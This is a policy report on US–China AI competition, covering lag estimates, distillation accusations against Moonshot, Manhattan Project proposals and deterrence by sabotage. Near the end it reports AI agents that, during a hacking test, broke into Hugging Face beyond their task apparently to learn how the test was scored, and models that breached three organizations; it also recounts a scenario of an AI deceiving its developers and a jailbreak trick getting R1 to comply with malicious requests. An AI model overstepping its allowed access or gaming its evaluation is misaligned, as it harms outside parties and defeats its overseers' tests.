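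The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 46 percent, compared with 63 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September 2025, the center had also found that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. None of the estimates of the American lead in months account for a lag in safeguards like this one.

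Company heads and officials mostly give similar estimates of how far China lags. PolitiFact collected several in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said six months, and David Sacks had earlier said three to six. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model in about six to 18 months. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted permission to sell chips to China, said it was "nanoseconds" behind.

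| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| Sacks, June 2025 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 |
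| Sheehan, January 2026 | Time for a Chinese company to match the best new American model | 6 to 18 |
| Trump, September 2026 | The American lead over China | 12 to 18 |

### Testing Trump's claim

Trump had been saying for months that the United States was ahead "by a lot". His September figure is more useful because it can be checked. If the lead was a year, the best Chinese model in September 2026 should have been no better than the best American model of September 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 had already scored slightly more in April 2026, and Moonshot released a much stronger model in July.

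A lead of a year and a half looks even less likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best American models in March 2025, scores 142, more than nine points below K2.6.

American companies have kept releasing stronger models since Epoch's May estimate, so the lead may have grown. Trump's claim could also be true of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, or of chips, where the American advantage is much larger. For models people can use, his figure is probably at least twice the actual lead.

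### Kimi K3 and distillation

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model anyone had announced. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the model beat GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old, on several tests, though many of these results came from Moonshot. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it did not have enough computing power.

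K3 was also more useful than R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 can do many of the programming tasks companies pay Anthropic for.

The US government soon accused Moonshot of copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is a normal technique. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's answers to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

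On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP" (Hamit 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

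Kratsios did not publish his information. The public evidence came from elsewhere:

- In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot.
- Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude.
- Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, analyzed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them.

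The February accusation is the strongest of these, if Anthropic's account is accurate, but it came before Fable existed. A model that calls itself Claude has probably learned from Claude's outputs, but this doesn't show which version they came from. Moonshot also could have collected them unintentionally, because the internet contains a lot of text written by AI. DeepSeek gave the same explanation in 2025, after OpenAI accused it of distillation. Guo and colleagues wrote that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of V3's main training.

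Anthropic released Fable only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and some experts doubted that this was enough time for Fable to be K3's main source. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. This is a good objection to the idea that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used Fable to improve a nearly finished model, since the last stages of training can be short. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. Huang also disagreed with the White House, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

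Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusations by July 23. The Chinese government had called similar earlier accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation.

On the published evidence, Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs, but the White House has not shown how much this contributed to K3. The size of the contribution matters because a company that depends on copying can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it, and will fall further behind if American companies block the copying. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models in April 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind as this cooperation improves, copying was probably important to their progress.

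### Forecasts for 2027

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that the open-weight lag had shrunk from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". His prediction extends a trend that Epoch's index does not show. If Epoch's lag kept growing by a month every seven months, it would reach nearly seven months by the end of 2027. If the AI Security Institute's cyber estimate kept falling as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would be about two months by then. Each trend rests on only two estimates, so neither is reliable.

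Sheehan's range implies that a Chinese company will match Fable, released in June 2026, between December 2026 and December 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts China's leading project about two months behind in late 2027, but only after Chinese spies steal an American model.

The new American limits on renting chips could slow Chinese developers in 2027, and so could better defenses against distillation. Both would take time to affect new models, because companies have already trained some of the models they will release next year.

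### What people use the number for

Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite a small American lead. Amodei argued after R1 that controls were more important because China was close. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, however, concludes from V3 that even the most effective limits on hardware cannot completely stop a country's models from improving. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first American limits did not cover, so V3 is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of what strict rules would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

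The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. A four-month lag could mean that controls failed, or that they prevented a tie.

A large lead can also be used to argue for or against slowing down. Trump said in August that the United States was "way ahead" and should regulate AI only in ways that let its companies keep leading, according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In September he put the lead at a year or more while rejecting calls to halt development. Someone who wants to slow down could cite the same figure, because three extra months of safety testing would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead, compared with three-quarters of a four-month lead.

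Even that calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed while American ones waited. If the Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, they would have no new American models to learn from during the delay. So if American officials are right that China's progress comes from copying, a pause would reduce the American lead by less than it appears, at least if American companies kept their unreleased models secure.

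## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the future of AI. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, much as it had built the atomic bomb, and he thought this was the least dangerous option. Five months later an official commission asked Congress to start such a program. Congress has not done so, and private companies still build America's most advanced AI.

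Aschenbrenner also made the best-known case that racing can improve safety. He argued that if the United States is far enough ahead, it can slow down when its AI becomes dangerous without losing its lead. People who want America to win and also worry about losing control of AI often rely on this claim.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and in the efficiency of AI programs, and concluded that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected perhaps a hundred million copies of such a system to take over AI research and do a decade's work in a year, leading to superintelligence by 2030. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on this forecast, according to Lawfare, so he stood to gain if investors believed it.

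In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that superintelligence would be decisive in a war. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a two-year lead would be worth more than 20 years of progress at the old pace, about as much as the coalition's lead. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but Aschenbrenner thought the country with the lead could defeat even a nuclear-armed enemy by finding its submarines and missile launchers and destroying them before they fired.

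He expected China to become competitive once its leaders understood what AGI meant. China could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the research secrets it lacked, or a finished model. He thought someone could explain the key secrets in an hour-long call, and that a spy who copied a model's parameters would not need the secrets.

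The part about chips has held up poorly so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, so it has a reason to cite such figures, but Chinese companies' own complaints about shortages support the same conclusion.

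Aschenbrenner concluded that only a state project could keep AGI safe from Chinese spies. In *The Project*, he imagined the leading laboratories merging, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought a company head who controlled superintelligence might overthrow the government, so superintelligence should be under the same chain of command as other weapons. He called his main claim descriptive, meaning that the government would step in whether or not anyone liked it. He was not confident that the government would do the job well.

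Government control might not be enough to keep spies out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing parts could have Chinese sabotage devices inside its data centers, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Making the parts in America would take years.

Finally, Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would leave time for safety. He thought developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that they could control their systems, and that a country two years ahead could do this while one only two months ahead would press on. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful" because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He preferred to wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere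 in its affairs.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he did not seriously consider a pause and was too pessimistic about working with other countries. It is also unclear what losing the race would mean. *China Derangement Syndrome* separates several fears that people often confuse: that China would conquer other countries, that it would become richer and more admired, and that its government would become impossible to overthrow. Only conquest would threaten "the free world's very survival", which Aschenbrenner said was at stake.

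### What the Commission recommended

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Its annual report of November 19, 2024, includes a technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), that asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of the report's 32 recommendations.

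The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defense purchasing rules, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

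Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission and an adviser to the head of the defense-software company Palantir, said that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. But the chapter's key findings on AI gave little reason to hurry. The Commission thought the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models, and called China's success mixed. It called for a race to AGI without listing a Chinese AGI program in those findings or showing that China was racing.

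The proposal also assumed that companies needed the government's money. At its height the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today. Four American companies planned to spend more than five times that in 2026. The government could add security, faster permits and the power to make rival companies work together, but the Commission's recommendation dealt mainly with money and priority.

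### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Scientists would use the platform to test ideas and automate experiments in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. In December, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

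| | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The Commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | AGI, then superintelligence | AGI | Faster scientific research |
| Who does the work | Leading laboratories, merged under government direction | Companies with government contracts | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | Trillions of dollars | No amount given | Whatever Congress provides to the department |
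| American AI companies | Stop competing with one another | Keep competing | Keep competing |

The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its slogan and in the laboratories involved, several of which began as part of the bomb program. It has no AGI target and does not put any AI company under government control. The order's reference to a race for global technology dominance is an example of race framing, but a government trying to reach superintelligence first would not start with better software for scientists.

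Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project has not passed, but events so far suggest that he understood technology better than politics. Dubach checked his dated forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. In particular, Washington loosened its export controls, although Aschenbrenner's argument implied that it would tighten them.

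### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence make racing a bad idea. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

If so, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. It could use hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the United States to avoid this, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not realize what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to beat. The Americans might try to keep their project secret, but its data centers, electricity use and missing researchers would reveal it. Or China might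 hold back because it expected to win the race itself, in which case the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States finished first, it would be especially likely to lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the American one. A lasting advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals would have time to copy or interfere with AI that improved gradually. A sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

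Even a well-controlled superintelligence could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Aschenbrenner trusts existing laws and institutions to restrain those few people. That seems better than trusting a company's board, but those institutions have never had to restrain anyone with a perfectly obedient army.

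Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma that Miller described. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The paper's example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0, but the paper's table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint each country's best choice whatever the other does.

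Using the corrected numbers, suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent, which requires very little trust in the rival.

The threshold is low because winning alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes, like Aschenbrenner, that America could win safely and govern well afterwards might choose a number that high. The disagreement is about how good victory would be, which game theory can't settle.

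In another of their examples, restraint requires much more trust. American leaders see a 10 percent risk of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves. They therefore go ahead, and would stop only if they were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build it. The example leaves out the risk of war, and including it would make restraint more attractive.

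Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough trust, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that look different from ordinary ones. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Companies also use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, so a satellite photograph can show that a data center exists but not what it is used for.

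### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also argue that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and they base their strategy on this expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt had chaired the earlier commission that urged America to win.

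They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate. A state's interference could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training data, models or chip factories.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centers.
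4. Missiles destroy the data centers.
5. The state threatens other targets or widens the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the early steps to be enough in most cases. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They also think building underground would not protect a project, because it would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project.

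"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage would restrain both countries, since neither would spend heavily on a project that its rival would disable. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would make clear how they might respond to a threatening project, put large data centers far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

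*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is attractive because, unlike a race, it would slow both countries down. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make deterrence harder. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, which requires knowing how close the rival is. A state that acts too early has attacked an ordinary business, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have an AI that can defend itself.

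A dangerous advance might not be visible from outside, since AI systems could make rapid research progress inside a data center that looks unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, but their own strategy needs much of the information that verification would require. They reply that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but inspections that worked well enough for this strategy would also make a treaty more practical.

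Another weakness of secret sabotage is that the target may not know anyone attacked it, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids a diplomatic crisis, but a government can't be deterred by an attack it never notices, and it might also blame a rival for an accident.

The risk of escalation grows if data centers become hard to hack, because a state could then threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* considers that situation dangerously unstable. But good computer security is desirable for almost every other reason, including keeping models away from terrorists. To keep hacking available as an alternative to missiles, companies would have to protect their systems from criminals while leaving them open to foreign saboteurs, which Congress seems very unlikely to accept.

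Hendrycks and colleagues are more persuasive as critics of a Manhattan Project. They point out that satellites would easily spot it and that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The Commission had not mentioned the desert compound they describe, but a program openly devoted to winning a race to AGI would alarm China wherever it was.

### Whether a race to AGI would cause war

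In September 2025 the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays with conflicting views on what makes a race dangerous.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's AI is. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would end this uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. He argues that companies already cut corners to keep up, and that the consequences will get worse as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Kreps's view depends on openness, but a government that believed it was in a race for military dominance would be unlikely to publish its progress.

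James Fearon doubts the premise that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to destroy nearly all of an enemy's warheads at once, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. Even an enormous economic lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AI could let small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

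If Fearon is right, much of the case for a Manhattan Project fails, as does much of the case for sabotaging one. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to make its missiles useless might still attack. Mueller suggests that states threaten retaliation, reassure rivals by sharing information or technology, or protect their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to give up that protection.

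Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control would work badly for AGI because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards, such as distinct hardware, to make military AI recognizable. Katzke and Futerman had used Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work to argue that a narrow ban on superintelligence could succeed. The two positions are compatible only if inspectors can distinguish a superintelligence project from a large commercial one, which nobody has yet had to try.

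### Whether China is in this race

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh challenges the belief that China is racing America to superintelligence. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to do this, and warns that Americans could cause such a race by acting as if it were already happening. China's plans support his view, since they prioritize using AI in factories and hospitals over developing AGI.

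Aschenbrenner could accept much of this. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, so evidence that it hasn't done so yet does not refute him. He expected increasingly impressive AI to be enough to wake it. But a public American program to reach AGI first would alarm the Party much more, and the resulting Chinese effort would then seem to prove that the program had been necessary.

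*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that China starts a national AI effort on its own. In mid-2026 its leaders combine the country's AI companies and concentrate new chips at a site beside a nuclear power station. China still lacks computing power, so its spies steal an American model early in 2027. In reality, Chinese companies were still competing with one another in 2026, and by May there was no sign that the state had pooled their chips.

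The scenario has two endings. In both, Americans find signs that their best AI is deceiving them while China is close behind. In one, they continue because they fear losing to China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, the government gives the leading company the computing power of its American rivals, and researchers build a safer system. The second ending resembles Aschenbrenner's project, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not present it as a recommendation.

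Kokotajlo already thought 2027 was somewhat early when the AI 2027 scenario came out, and in November 2025 he put his estimate at around 2030. Kokotajlo's group has continued to revise its forecasts. Later dates would also give China's chipmakers more time to catch up and its government more time to decide what it wants.

### Whether a lead buys safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader knows it is ahead, stays ahead while slowing down, and chooses to use the lead for safety. The 2013 race model supports the basic idea that a lead can help, but it assumes the leader wants to be safe.

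Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026. It argued that close competition would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter export controls and less copying of American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but it takes the dangers of AI more seriously than most companies do.

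The forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* adds that it matters which country leads. America is ahead now, so China could probably gain only a narrow lead, with both countries rushing, while America might gain a wide one. This is a reason to prefer an American lead if one country must lead, but it doesn't show that the leader would slow down.

The leading country also has to know how large its lead is, and estimates of the American lead range from a few months to a year and a half. If the lowest estimates are right, the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner imagined could put China ahead. American leaders who fear that the lower estimates are right may refuse to pause even if the higher ones are correct.

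The United States could lose its lead while still relying on it. Aschenbrenner himself thought that spies could take away most of America's advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead won't last if China can steal the research, and that China has more reason to attack if it can't. The United States would also have no obvious point at which it could stop guarding its lead. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line.

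Aschenbrenner proposes that America use its lead to secure a lasting agreement, as he says it did with nuclear weapons. The history does not fit this well, because the main nuclear agreements came after America had lost its monopoly. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, with Soviet support. A country that is about to lose permanently may prefer sabotage to relying on the winner's promise to treat it well.

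Even with a large and secure lead, the United States might not use it to slow down. An American company that slowed down could lose customers to an American rival long before China caught up. A merged national project would solve this problem, which is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's plan. The Genesis Mission doesn't attempt such a merger. In September 2026, Trump didn't want to use the lead for a pause either, although by his own estimate of its size the country had time for one.

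The original Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. Its scientists started work because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers showing that the Germans were far from building one, but the project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, decided that its original purpose had disappeared and went home to Britain, while almost everyone else stayed.

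## China as an argument against regulation and pauses

By 2018 American companies were telling Congress that strict technology rules would help China, and in 2026 Trump gave the same reason for refusing to slow AI down. Legislators have often ignored the argument, but Trump has acted on it repeatedly. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who now wants to slow AI down, says that China limits how much America can do so.

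### Facebook before the Senate

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", as Transformer recounts. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but asked Congress to leave them room to innovate, because otherwise "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A news photographer also captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it.

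Congress passed no general privacy law, but China was probably not the main reason. Members had disagreed for years about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. The Federal Trade Commission still fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and users in Illinois won a $650 million settlement under an older state law on facial data. In 2021 Facebook shut down its system for facial recognition, which Zuckerberg had used as his example of where America might fall behind, and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people.

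### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

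The legislature passed it anyway in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although a small model could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky. He did not mention China in his veto message, but he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so he may have been more worried about companies leaving for other states.

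Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require them to run any particular test. The opposition to SB 1047 probably influenced what SB 53 contained, but it did not stop California from passing a law.

### Attempts to override the states

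The next campaign was for pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". On July 1, five months after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had heard from Republican governors who wanted to keep their powers, and from people who feared losing state protections for children and musicians.

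Trump tried again in November 2025, writing on social media that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He asked Congress to put one in the annual defense act, but Congress left it out. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from the states. A president can't repeal a state law, however, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, later that month.

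The White House then proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. In July, the AGORA database of AI policies listed it as not yet enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), and people were still arguing about pre-emption in December.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The fate of pre-emption suggests this is an exaggeration. Competition with China is a better argument for funding and export controls, which place little burden on most voters, than for removing laws they like.

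Companies also cite China when they ask for things that have little to do with safety rules. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these proposals may be good, but citing China for all of them doesn't show which ones would help the United States compete with it.

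People can also use the argument to discredit those who want cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

### The agent attacks and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site unrelated to their task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

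Some of the year's slowdowns came before these disclosures and some after. The government caused the first two in the table, which Fortune (2026) described in July.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | The government, through export controls |
| OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Delayed, then split into restricted tiers | The government |
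| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced in August | The company |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | The company |
| OpenAI | Other training of its most capable models, and their use of tools | From September, until it had better safeguards | The company |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September | The company |

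OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August without waiting for Chinese companies to do the same, so American companies do sometimes slow down alone. But the pauses were short and covered only part of their work. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model, six days later. Companies also have commercial reasons to pause when their agents break into other businesses, because they risk lawsuits and losing customers. The pauses show that companies will stop to repair a fault, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

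Companies have been less willing to stop when asked to do so for the sake of general caution. In 2023 an open letter called on all laboratories to take a six-month pause from training models stronger than GPT-4. None of the leading laboratories did so, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started his own AI company that year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

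The US government's export controls took an American company's best models off the market for weeks, which is evidence against the view that rivalry always pushes America to go faster.

### The staff letter

On July 28 more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. The blogger thezvi supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but pointed out that the signatories were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to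 slow down now.

The employees reasoned that no company or country can slow progress alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same point about companies. Zuckerberg's 2018 argument also started from the premise that rivals won't stop, but he concluded that Congress should be careful about restricting American companies, while the employees concluded that governments should make it possible to restrict everyone.

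### What Amodei wrote about China

In January 2026 Amodei gave an audience in Davos the usual reason for not slowing down, that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Eight months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

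He still feared China, but he had become more afraid of AI, because it had started to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government support, partly because the law restricts agreements between competitors. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Altman agreed the industry should pace frontier AI development.

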